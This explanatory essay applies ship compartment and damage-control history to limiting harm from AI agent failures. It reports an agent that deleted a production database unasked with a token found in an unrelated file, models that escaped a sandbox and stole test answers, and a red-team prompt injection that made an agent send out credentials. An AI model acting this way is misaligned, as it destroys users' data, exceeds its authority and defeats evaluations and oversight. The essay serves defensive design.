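# Limiting the damage from a single AI agent failure: lessons from ship compartments and damage control

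## How one failure spreads through an AI agent deployment

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account. It needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that other computer systems accept as proof of authority. An agent deployment consists of one or more agents, their tools and credentials, the data and computers they access, and the people who operate them. Because one agent may hold credentials for many systems, a single mistake or successful attack can do harm far outside the agent's task. Shipbuilders long faced a similar problem, how to keep one hole from sinking a whole ship, and some of their solutions also apply to agents.

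### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave another for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. These are more reliable than the retellings, two of which include details that don't fit them. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes what is evidently the same incident and says the backups could not be recovered.

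The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. It was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before touching production, the live system customers use. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, though nobody had asked for the deletion. Deleting the volume required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that Railway would also accept it for deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single command-line request, and the volume turned out to hold production data.

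Railway's systems ran the command because the token was valid, as they would have for any automated script. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours, with a chance to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent called had no delay. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added one.

The backups seemed to be lost too, because Crane understood that Railway kept them on the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, while Crane helped rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway had separate off-site copies, however. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides confirmed the data was recovered. Railway's chief executive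 said it was restored 30 minutes after he and Crane made contact.

Engineers use the term blast radius for everything that one failing or hijacked agent can read, change, send or destroy before something outside it stops it. Jarmak says the radius ends where the next action would need a new authorisation decision. At PocketOS it included a whole Railway account, which the founder did not know. "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius," Jarmak writes, and the case supports this fairly well. The agent was working under written rules, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Those rules may have made a deletion less likely, but they did not limit what the token could delete.

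Afterwards Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it fluently listed the rules it had broken. Press reports called this a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, cautions that a model can produce such an explanation without any causal link to what happened, and recommends using session logs instead. This caution holds even though ServiceNow sells software for governing agents.

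The usual remedy for a token like Crane's is least privilege, the rule that a program or person holds only the permissions its current task needs, and only while it needs them. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have followed it. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. As described, none of those limits separates permission to edit a domain from permission to delete a volume. A token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have needed access to production, where it could still have deleted the volume. Railway also supports OAuth, which comes closer to least privilege because a user grants an outside application specific permissions.

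Long-lived tokens of this sort are common. Many agents reach outside systems through small programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for agent tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Deletion is only one kind of harm an agent can cause within its blast radius. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed or exposed files. Overwriting and other faulty writes made up 44% of them, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover the files, 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of them. Leaks are worse in one respect, because restoring a backup cannot undo them.

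### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one task and *D* is the damage it would cause, the expected loss per task is *p* × *D*. Suppose an agent wipes a test database worth $1,000 once in every 1,000 tasks, for an average loss of $1 per task. Its successor fails only once in every 10,000 tasks, so the team lets it work on a production system worth $1 million. The expected loss is now $100 per task. The average also doesn't show that a small company might absorb $1,000 losses indefinitely but not survive a single $1 million loss.

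In that example, better behaviour leads to wider access, which is why the second part of the risk can grow while the first falls. People give an agent more to do because it has been doing well, and each new job tends to bring a new credential. Anthropic describes this happening internally. A year earlier, it would have refused outright to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and now such access is routine.

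There is decent evidence that some failures have become less likely. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in 5–6% of cases, so a small probability *p* per attempt can still add up when an attacker can easily try again. Human supervision adds limited protection. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

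*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and tracked downloads for those with download records. It separates tools that only read or analyse data from action tools, which make changes such as editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use and probably reflect what developers are trying out more than what companies run every day, but measurement alone is unlikely to explain so large a shift. Stein also points out that the model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harm.

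### Three sources of failure

Anthropic sorts failures by where they start: with the user, with the model or with an outside attacker.

Users misuse agents through carelessness more often than on purpose. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down. The agents ran on machines that held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers had recently made and planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not record a security incident. Nothing in the set-up would have stopped the same command from deleting a table that mattered. This is a single anonymised case, so it cannot show how common such set-ups are.

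Model misbehaviour means harmful action that no one requested. Some of it is error. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes several examples. In one, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol garbled a folder name and erased the user's home directory. In another, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believes the instruction was lost when the agent condensed its conversation history.

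More capable models make fewer such blunders, but Anthropic finds them better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid. Developers commonly confine agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), they exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers.

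Outside attackers can attack the software around an agent as they would any other software. They can also use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, file or email, so that it acts for someone other than its user. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's own defences, persuaded a colleague to paste a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. It read like routine set-up instructions, but one step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's training was little help because the instruction appeared to come from the user, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have followed the same script. Two barriers outside the model would have worked: a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's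 reach, and egress control, which restricts where a program may send data.

Real failures often have more than one cause. The PocketOS agent acted on its own initiative, but it could do so only because someone had left a powerful token in an ordinary file. Blame can also be disputed. In the autumn of 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season, and the backup system failed. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

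Security research concentrates on attackers, but the public record suggests that many failures involve no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events, some of which involve physical machines and not language models. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 56 concern attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and 44 of these did real harm. Another 38 had no attacker, and 34 of those did real harm. These counts include only what people chose to publish, so they cannot give a failure rate for either kind. They do show that a deployment secured only against hostile input would remain open to a large class of known failures. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker.

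Limiting what an agent can reach does not require knowing what will cause a failure. If a credential never enters the sandbox, a careless user cannot expose it there, a model searching for a shortcut cannot find it there, and an attacker cannot make the agent send it out.

### The vocabulary of ships

A ship's hull is its watertight outer body. Bulkheads are upright walls inside the hull, and the watertight ones divide it into compartments so that a hole floods only one. Progressive flooding is the spread of water from damaged compartments into undamaged ones through openings, along pipes or over the tops of walls. Damage control is the organised work of finding, confining and repairing damage while the ship stays in service. Engineers use these terms for agents because designers in both fields plan for a breach. Naval architects expect that a collision will eventually open the hull, and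 Anthropic expects that defences inside the model will never be 100% effective. In an agent deployment, a compartment is a set of data and powers that nothing outside the set can reach without fresh authorisation. By that definition, PocketOS's staging and production systems were one compartment, because a token stored in a file gave access from one to the other. The backups that Crane was counting on were in the same compartment.

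## How ships came to be divided into watertight compartments

Shipbuilders put walls across hulls for centuries before anyone could calculate whether the walls would save a ship. Most later improvements followed a sinking that exposed a faulty assumption in the previous design.

### Chinese junks

In 1973, workers dredging a canal near the Chinese port of Quanzhou found the hull of a trading ship from about 1277. Twelve bulkheads divided it into thirteen compartments. Marco Polo, who lived in China between 1275 and 1292, wrote that the larger ships there also had thirteen holds, separated by strong planks. He wrote that if a rock or a whale broke the hull, the crew located the damaged hold, moved its cargo into the others and made repairs, "for the water cannot pass from one hold to another".

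The wreck does not match his account on that point. Its bulkheads have limber holes, gaps about 250 mm high and 90 mm wide at the keel that let bilge water drain along the ship. *Maritime Archaeology in the People's Republic of China* (Green, Burningham and colleagues, 1997) reports that every excavated Asian ship with bulkheads has such holes, and that none of the wrecks contained a stopper for them. If water stood a metre higher on one side of a bulkhead than on the other, an open hole of the Quanzhou size would pass roughly 60 litres a second, or more than 200 tonnes an hour, and flood the next hold fairly quickly.

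The missing stoppers are weaker evidence than the holes, since a crew could have plugged the gaps with rags that have since rotted. The builders had also sealed the bulkheads with putty, which suggests they wanted at least to slow the water down. Indigenous Boats (2012), a blog about traditional craft, adds that observers always found the compartments of more modern junks watertight, so fully watertight holds may have been a later development.

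The Quanzhou bulkheads also helped to hold the hull together, because the builders fixed the hull planks to them with iron brackets and placed the joints between plank ends there. The bulkheads kept cargoes apart too, and Indigenous Boats, citing Polo, says that a different merchant hired each compartment, though neither use needs a perfect seal. Bulkheads were already an old idea when the Quanzhou ship was built. The thesis *Principles in East Asian Shipbuilding Traditions* traces them to Chinese river ships of the Tang dynasty (618–907).

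### Iron steamers and the first British laws

Watertight bulkheads were introduced in Britain with iron steamers in the 1830s. Charles Wye Williams, a Dublin steamship owner, reasoned that no crew could pump water out as fast as a serious hole let it in, so the practical course was to confine the water to the section where it entered. Hebert's *Subdivision Of Steam Vessel Hull* reprints his argument, which mentions Chinese trade barges as a precedent. Williams wanted iron bulkheads because the warmth of a ship shrank timber ones until they leaked. In wooden ships, he also filled the spaces between the hull's frames for 18 inches on either side of each bulkhead so that water could not leak around the edges.

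Williams tested this on a new ship, the *Royal Adelaide*, in front of members of the British Association, a scientific society. He had a hole bored in the bow section and let the water rise until it was level with the sea outside, which lowered the bow by six inches. Then he pumped that section out and flooded the one behind it, and the bow sank by twelve inches. This was a good test of a single hole, but Hebert describes no trial with both sections flooded together. Williams also thought that the compartments at the bow and stern could be lower than the main deck because the water would never rise that far, but this is true only while the ship stays nearly level.

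The walls were cheap. In *Iron Bulkheads*, Hebert puts the cost at £290 for each of two vessels and complains that too few owners had copied them. Parliament then passed the *Steam Navigation Act 1846*, which required every new iron steamer of 100 tons or more to have one watertight partition in front of the engine room and another behind it. An owner who ignored the rule risked a fine of up to £100, about a third of what Williams's walls cost, but customs officers were also supposed to stop the ship from sailing.

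HMS *Birkenhead*, an iron ship of the Royal Navy launched in 1845, is the usual cautionary example from this period. She had eight watertight compartments, according to ShipIndex's *HMS Birkenhead*. The navy designed her as a frigate but converted her into a troopship, and she was wrecked off Danger Point, near the Cape of Good Hope, on 26 February 1852. Passengers in History's *Birkenhead HMS* puts the deaths at 454, most of them soldiers. Many retellings add that the navy had cut openings in her bulkheads to make the troop quarters more convenient. This is plausible but unconfirmed without a naval record or scholarly study to support it. Better-documented ships show the same conflict between keeping bulkheads intact and making a ship convenient to use.

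Two years later, Parliament extended the rule. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 called for partitions dividing every iron steamship into at least three equal parts, according to a summary in the Life-boat Journal's *The Merchant Shipping Act, 1854*. Parliament later repealed the requirement. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for shipping as President of the Board of Trade, defended the repeal in 1882. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he argued that a legal minimum tends to become the maximum in practice, and said that ships had gained more and better bulkheads since the repeal.

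A Board of Trade official made the same case to a parliamentary committee in 1887, saying that ships had gone from two bulkheads to "four, five, and six bulkheads directly". When lawyers revisited this evidence at the 1912 *Titanic* inquiry, the judge offered another explanation. In the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell*, the judge says he had heard that Lloyd's began to require more bulkheads at about the same time, so owners would have fitted them to get insurance. If so, one outside requirement had replaced another, and the episode is little evidence of what owners do when left alone.

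### Fewer lifeboats for better bulkheads

In 1890 the Board of Trade offered an incentive in its Rule 12, which let a ship with "efficient watertight compartments" carry only half of the additional boats and rafts she would otherwise need. A committee chaired by Sir Edward Harland, founder of Harland & Wolff, which later built the *Titanic*, then had to decide what counted as efficient. It settled on a ship that could float in moderate weather with two compartments open to the sea.

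Allowing ships with good bulkheads to carry fewer lifeboats leaves people worse off when the bulkheads fail, which is when they need the boats. The allowance did make some sense, because lifeboats are little use if a ship sinks before the crew can launch them. In 1912 both the judge and the government's lawyer still thought it obvious that keeping a ship afloat mattered more than carrying a large number of boats.

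Few owners took the offer. *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, records only 103 applications in 18 years, of which the Board approved 69. Some owners did build to the committee's standard, but when a member of Parliament proposed in 1895 to make it compulsory, the government replied that it expected "much resistance", according to Hansard. In 1912 the Board still could not require more than four watertight bulkheads, however large the ship.

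The Board also left its table of lifeboat requirements unchanged from 1894 to 1912, while the largest ships more than tripled in size. The table's top category was ships of "10,000 and upwards" tons. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser for most of that time, gave the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry three reasons: Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, larger ships had better compartments, and owners were already carrying more boats than the law required. The judge saw merit in these reasons but did not think they justified the delay. The safety record was weak evidence, because a few years without a disaster reveal little about the risk of a rare accident. Larger ships also put more lives at risk in a single accident.

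### The *Titanic*

The *Titanic* had fifteen bulkheads running from side to side, which divided her length into sixteen compartments, according to the British Government's *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'* (1912). Eight bulkheads, two near the bow and six from just behind the middle of the ship to the stern, were watertight up to D deck, which was 20 feet above the waterline at its lowest point. The other seven, including those around the forward boiler rooms, stopped one deck lower, at E deck, which was only 11 feet above the waterline at its lowest point.

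The decks above the compartments were not watertight, apart from small areas, and water could rise through their large hatchways. Each compartment was in effect a box without a lid, so its walls would hold water back only while their tops stayed above the water inside.

The Titanic's designers spaced its bulkheads so that it would float with any two compartments open to the sea, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect*. It could float with any three adjacent compartments flooded, with three exceptions, according to the enthusiasts' site Titanicology. The inquiry found that it would even have floated with the four foremost compartments flooded, although the water would have risen above some of the forward bulkheads. It could not float if the next compartment, boiler room No. 6, flooded as well.

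Shortly before midnight on 14 April 1912, an iceberg opened the Titanic's first five compartments. The damage was about ten feet above the keel, and in No. 2 hold it broke into a passage three and a half feet inside the hull. Within ten minutes, water stood about 14 feet above the keel in the five compartments, more than the ship's pumps could handle. The iceberg also made a small hole in boiler room No. 5, where the leak was no stronger than the flow from a deck hose.

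Witnesses gave the inquiry enough detail to follow the water through the ship.

| Time after the collision | What the inquiry established |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Water was 8 feet deep above the double bottom in boiler room No. 6 |
| 20 minutes | The mail room, in No. 3 hold, was afloat |
| 40 minutes | Water was about 3 feet above E deck in No. 2 hold |
| About 1 hour | Water had probably reached the top of the wall behind boiler room No. 6 |
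| 1 hour 40 minutes | Boiler rooms Nos. 3, 2 and 1 were still dry |

The weight of water in the front of the ship pulled down the bow and the tops of the forward bulkheads. Once the water in boiler room No. 6 reached E deck, it ran over the bulkhead into boiler room No. 5, and the added weight lowered the bow further. The water would then pass over the next bulkhead into No. 4, and so on towards the stern, so the ship could sink without any of these bulkheads breaking.

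Water also got into the bow from above. The hole there had flooded only a tank at the bottom of the foremost compartment, and the space above the tank stayed largely clear for an hour. Then, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, the bow sank until C deck was under water, and the sea came down through a small crew hatch to the decks below.

Open doors made little difference to the sinking. All but three of the bulkheads had doors, many of them to let passengers move between blocks of cabins. Officers on the bridge almost immediately closed twelve doors in the engine and boiler rooms electrically. Crew members later reopened some of those further aft to bring a suction pipe forward. The inquiry concluded that this had no appreciable effect, and that leaving the doors open might have kept the ship afloat slightly longer, because water running aft would have held the bow up a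 little. But the judge wrote that with different damage, the arrangements for closing the doors might decide whether a ship survived.

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry took expert advice on several changes to the layout that might have saved the *Titanic*. The experts advised that she would have stayed afloat, despite all the flooding that witnesses had definitely established, if she had had a watertight deck over the compartments or if the wall behind boiler room No. 5 had extended up to C deck. Both answers assume that boiler room No. 4 was sound, and the evidence about that was poor. The modern historian Chirnside points out in *FAQ* that No. 4 was later taking in water too, which he thinks people often overlook. If it was filling seriously, one higher wall would not have been enough.

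The inquiry also considered lengthwise walls. These would have kept the water to one side, so the ship would have leaned but stayed afloat, and the crew could have straightened her by flooding suitable spaces on the other side. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, already had two such walls and an inner hull almost three feet inside the outer one. In 1862 a rock tore a gash more than 80 feet long in her outer hull, and she still reached New York. But lengthwise walls can capsize a ship if one side floods and nobody corrects the lean, so the judge passed the general question to a committee of specialists.

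The *Titanic* met the standards of her time. The inquiry called her efficiently designed for "the contingencies which she was intended to meet", and her bulkheads were higher than Harland's committee required. Her owners never asked to use the lifeboat bargain, so it did not reduce the number of boats she carried. She had boats for 1,178 people, more than the 962 the rules required, but 2,201 people were on board. The inquiry put the number of dead at 1,490.

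### The conventions of 1914 and 1929

The disaster led maritime countries to sign the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea in London in January 1914. The convention required lifeboat places for everyone on board, which ended the practice of letting ships with better bulkheads carry fewer lifeboats. A passenger ship's bulkheads also had to be close enough together that the flooding the rules allowed for would not submerge a line three inches below the deck at which the bulkheads ended. This addressed the danger of water passing over the bulkheads. Longer ships, and ships that mainly carried passengers, needed closer spacing.

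The First World War prevented the convention from taking effect as planned, although some countries adopted parts of it. A replacement, produced by a second conference in 1929, kept the same approach to spacing and came into force in 1933. Both conventions also restricted openings in bulkheads and required crews to practise closing the doors.

These rules were mainly meant to keep enough of the hull above water. A damaged ship can also capsize while it still has plenty of buoyancy, and only later conventions set minimum standards for stability after flooding. Two ferry disasters showed how much that stability mattered.

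### Open vehicle decks

A roll-on/roll-off ferry carries cars and lorries on a long deck with doors at the ends, so that drivers can board at one end and leave at the other. Bulkheads across the deck would get in the way and slow turnaround in port. Designers therefore put the watertight compartments below the vehicle deck and relied on the outer doors to keep the sea off the deck.

Water on such a deck is dangerous because of the free-surface effect: loose liquid runs to the lower side of a leaning ship, and its weight there makes her lean further. Naval architects measure a ship's initial resistance to leaning by her metacentric height, which has to be positive for her to float stably upright. If seawater covers a rectangular area of length *l* and width *b*, and the ship displaces a volume *V* of water, the metacentric height falls by

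*l* × *b*³ ÷ (12 × *V*).

Suppose a ferry displaces 10,000 cubic metres, has a metacentric height of 2 metres, and has water across a deck 100 metres long and 20 metres wide. The water would reduce the metacentric height by about 6.7 metres, far more than the 2 metres available. The formula does not include the water's depth, but depth still matters. A thin layer soon drains to one side and leaves the rest of the deck dry, after which the amount of water limits how far it can push the ship over. A few centimetres might leave the ferry with a slight lean, while half a metre could capsize it.

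Because the width is cubed, the direction of a wall matters greatly. One wall down the middle of the deck, from front to back, cuts the loss to a quarter, or about 1.7 metres in this example. A wall from side to side does not reduce it, because the two shorter pools together have the same effect as the long one. Side-to-side walls like the *Titanic*'s can still stop water from spreading along the deck, but not from moving across it.

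The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on the evening of 6 March 1987 with her bow doors open. The crewman whose job was to close them was asleep in his cabin, and the captain had no indicator on the bridge to show whether they were closed. Captains in the company had earlier asked for an indicator light, but managers had turned them down. The bow was also low in the water, because the crew had filled ballast tanks to line up the vehicle deck with the ramp in port. As the ship gathered speed, her bow wave rose high enough to enter the doors, and water spread across the vehicle deck. She capsized within minutes of leaving the harbour, killing 193 people.

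International rules soon required such indicators. They would not have saved the *Estonia*, whose crew had closed her doors before she left Tallinn for Stockholm. In a storm on 28 September 1994, waves broke the locks on her bow visor, the hinged outer section of the bow. As the visor fell away, it pulled open the loading ramp behind it. Water poured onto the vehicle deck and the ship heeled over. The official investigation concluded that water then came in through windows and other openings higher up and flooded the rest of the ship. She sank in less than an hour, and 852 people died.

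In both cases, the water came in above the compartments that should have kept the ship afloat. The water that sank the *Titanic* had also passed over her bulkheads. The rules made after each loss concentrated on the route the water had taken, first over the bulkheads and then through doors that someone had left open. From 1990, new ferries also had to meet a stricter survival standard, but the *Estonia* dated from 1980.

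Owners had good commercial reasons to want fewer bulkheads and more openings, since a ship might never need its bulkheads in its lifetime. The passenger doors on the *Titanic* and the clear deck of a ferry were useful every day. The token Crane created for routine work at PocketOS was convenient in a similar way.

A history of famous sinkings leaves out the occasions when bulkheads worked. Lawrence Beesley, who survived the *Titanic*, wrote in *Bulkheads and water-tight compartments* that crews had put into port after a collision, found a single compartment full of water, and sailed for home without disembarking their passengers. The owners of those ships had little reason to doubt the existing rules.

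After the *Estonia* sank, several northern European governments agreed in Stockholm in 1996 that ferries on their routes must be able to survive damage with up to half a metre of water on the vehicle deck. This went further than repairing the weakness the sinking had exposed, because the requirement applies however the water gets in. To comply, some owners added buoyancy along the sides of their ships, and others fitted barriers across the deck.

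## Calculating how much division is enough

The Stockholm agreement tests a ferry against damage that its drafters chose in advance. Before 2009, the main international rules for spacing a passenger ship's bulkheads worked the same way. The current rule averages over the many ways a collision might open the hull to get a single number, which designers compare with a required minimum. It is quite easy to apply the same arithmetic to an agent deployment, but much harder to find good probabilities to put into it.

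### Floodable length

The older calculation measures how much of a ship can fill before water reaches the tops of the bulkheads. The floodable length at any point is the longest stretch of hull, centred there, that can flood without the ship sinking past the margin line, which the 1914 convention set just below the tops of the bulkheads. According to Wärtsilä's *Floodable length*, it is usually greatest in the middle of the ship and smallest about a quarter of the ship's length from either end. Water in the middle lowers the hull fairly evenly, but water nearer one end also tips it.

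The contents of a space matter too, because a hold packed with cargo has less room for water. The 1989 code in the New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* assumes that water can fill 95% of a passenger space, 85% of a machinery space and 60% of a cargo space.

The designer multiplies the floodable length by a factor of subdivision to find the longest compartment the rule permits. Suppose the floodable length is 40 metres. A factor of 1.0 permits compartments of 40 metres, so the ship can survive the flooding of any one of them. A factor of 0.5 permits 20 metres, so the ship can survive the flooding of two neighbouring compartments. A factor of 0.6 permits 24 metres, but two of those add up to 48, which exceeds the floodable length. The owner pays for extra walls, but the ship is still sure to survive only one flooded compartment, though with a larger margin.

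In the New Zealand code the factor falls as ships get longer, and falls faster for ships that mainly carry passengers. For those, a ship of length *L* metres has a factor of

30.3 ÷ (*L* − 42) + 0.18.

This gives 1.0 at 79 metres, 0.5 at about 137 metres and 0.37 at 200 metres. A 200-metre ship that mainly carries cargo gets 0.60. United States federal regulations still use floodable length and a factor of subdivision for some vessels, according to the government's online edition, eCFR.

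The rule doesn't account for how likely any particular damage is. Suppose collisions make holes 5 metres long at random places along the side. If the bulkheads are 20 metres apart, about a quarter of the holes will cross a bulkhead and flood two compartments. If they are 10 metres apart, half will. Adding bulkheads makes each compartment smaller but makes a collision more likely to flood two at once, so a designer needs probabilities to judge whether adding them is worthwhile.

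### The attained index

In 1973, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, accepted a method based on probability as an alternative for passenger ships. This method became the main rule for passenger ships built from 2009, and the convention stopped using floodable length, as the UK government's *Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on Damage Stability* (2023) explains. According to IMO's *Damage Stability*, both methods are meant to divide a ship as efficiently as its service allows.

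The calculation produces the attained subdivision index,

*A* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ.

Each *i* is one damage case, either a single compartment or a group of adjacent ones. *p*ᵢ is the probability that a collision floods exactly that compartment or group, and *s*ᵢ is the probability that the ship then survives without sinking or capsizing. The sum of the products, *A*, is the probability of surviving a collision that floods the ship. The rule requires *A* to be at least as large as *R*, the required subdivision index.

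The values of *p* come from records of past collisions, which show where ships were struck and how far the holes extended. For a given ship, *p* depends only on where the watertight walls are. IMO's *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability* state that the records are too limited for an accurate distribution and that the method needs extensive simplification. The notes therefore present *A* as a useful way to compare ships rather than an exact probability of survival.

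The values of *s* depend on how strongly the flooded ship resists capsizing. When a ship leans, her weight pulls down along one line while the water pushes up along another, and the distance between the lines is the righting lever. Cichowicz, Olufsen and Vassalos (2019), in *Ro-Ro passenger ships*, give the core of the 2009 formula, which in one line is

*s* = [(*lever* ÷ 0.12) × (*range* ÷ 16)]^¼.

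Here *lever* is the largest righting lever in metres, and *range* is the span of angles, in degrees, over which the ship still rights itself. A ship that reaches both targets scores 1. The formula assumes waves of up to 4 metres, because nearly all recorded collisions happened in calmer seas. A flooded ship that could withstand only 2-metre waves would score 0.84. The score also falls if the ship leans enough to hamper evacuation, and it is zero if the ship settles at a lean of 15 degrees or more.

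A ship's weight changes from voyage to voyage, so designers calculate the index at three draughts, the draught being the depth of the keel below the waterline. The deepest draught is the ship's summer load line and the lightest is her lightest expected service condition. The third lies 60% of the way from the lightest to the deepest. The overall index is

*A* = 0.4 *A*(deepest) + 0.4 *A*(partial) + 0.2 *A*(lightest).

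On a passenger ship, the result at each of the three draughts must also reach 0.9*R*, which limits how much a good result at one draught can make up for a poor one at another. Cargo ships need only 0.5*R* at each draught.

Because *A* is an average, a ship could also have a high *A* and still be certain to sink if a small hole opened one particular compartment. IMO therefore kept a fixed test for passenger ships, which must survive specified minor damage anywhere along the hull. Cichowicz and colleagues point out that even with that test, a ship that meets the international rule can fail the Stockholm agreement's test with water on the vehicle deck.

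### The 2020 requirements

New passenger ships have had to meet a higher *R* since 2020, and it now depends on the number of people on board. A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency had recommended values after weighing the cost of better division against the deaths it would prevent. IMO lowered the recommendation twice before adopting it, and Cichowicz and colleagues call the result a political compromise. The formulas they print give these values:

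| People on board | *R* in the study's recommendation | *R* as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 6,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Nearly all of the compromise affected smaller ships. For a ship with 400 people, the permitted chance of loss after a flooding collision rose from 16% in the recommendation to 28% in the rule. According to the UK government, the European Parliament backed a stricter formula in March 2023 for vehicle ferries carrying up to 1,350 people. That formula permits a 22% chance of loss for a ferry with 400 people.

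IMO also raised the targets used to calculate *s* when the flooding involves a vehicle deck, from 0.12 to 0.20 metres for the righting lever and from 16 to 20 degrees for the range. A ferry that just met both old targets would have scored 1.0 for such damage, and now scores about 0.83. Cichowicz and colleagues compared the two versions with tests on model ships. The old targets were nearly always more lenient than the Stockholm standard. The new ones agreed with it much better, though with a lot of scatter.

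### An index for agents

The same calculation works for an agent deployment once its owner has decided what counts as survival. In the invented example below, a company gives an agent access to mail, source code, a staging system and payments. The company survives a failure if it is back to normal within a day, permanently loses no customer data, and loses no more money than it can absorb.

Suppose first that a single credential reaches everything. Then there is only one damage case, so *p* = 1. If the company would survive one such failure in five, *s* = 0.20 and *A* = 0.20.

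Now suppose the company divides the deployment into four compartments, each with its own credential. Some failures will still cross from one compartment to another.

| What the failure reaches | *p* | *s* | *p* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail only | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.294 |
| Code only | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| Staging only | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| Payments only | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Two compartments | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
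| Everything | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.00 | | *A* = 0.871 |

The chance that a failure ruins the company falls from 80% to about 13%. The agent still fails as often as before, because *A* describes only what happens after a failure begins.

The table also helps the owner decide where to spend effort next. Failures confined to payments are a tenth of all failures but almost a third of the ruinous ones (0.04 out of 0.129). If a cap on transfers raised *s* for payments from 0.60 to 0.90, *A* would rise to 0.901. Making mail perfectly safe would add only 0.006. IMO's reason for the minor-damage test applies here as well, because *A* is a respectable 0.871 even though the company survives a payments failure only 60% of the time. A sensible owner would set a minimum *s* for every compartment as well as a minimum for *A*.

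Real values for *s* and *p* are hard to get. A team can estimate *s* by practising recovery, but estimating *p* requires something like the collision records, and the public catalogues of agent incidents are too selective for that. An attacker would also choose where to strike, so *p* would no longer describe chance. The owner may also be wrong about where the compartments are, as at PocketOS. For now the index is best used as IMO uses it, to compare two designs under the same assumptions.

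### Dividing by customer

The four compartments in the example separate an agent's powers. A company that serves many customers can also separate the customers, so that a failure while handling one doesn't affect most of the others. Cloud providers do this with cells, which are separate copies of a service that each handle a share of the customers.

*Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a service with eight workers, which might be servers, queues or databases. If any worker can take any request, a request that crashes one worker moves on to the next until all eight have stopped. If the company splits the workers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to one pair, the same request stops one pair and affects a quarter of the customers.

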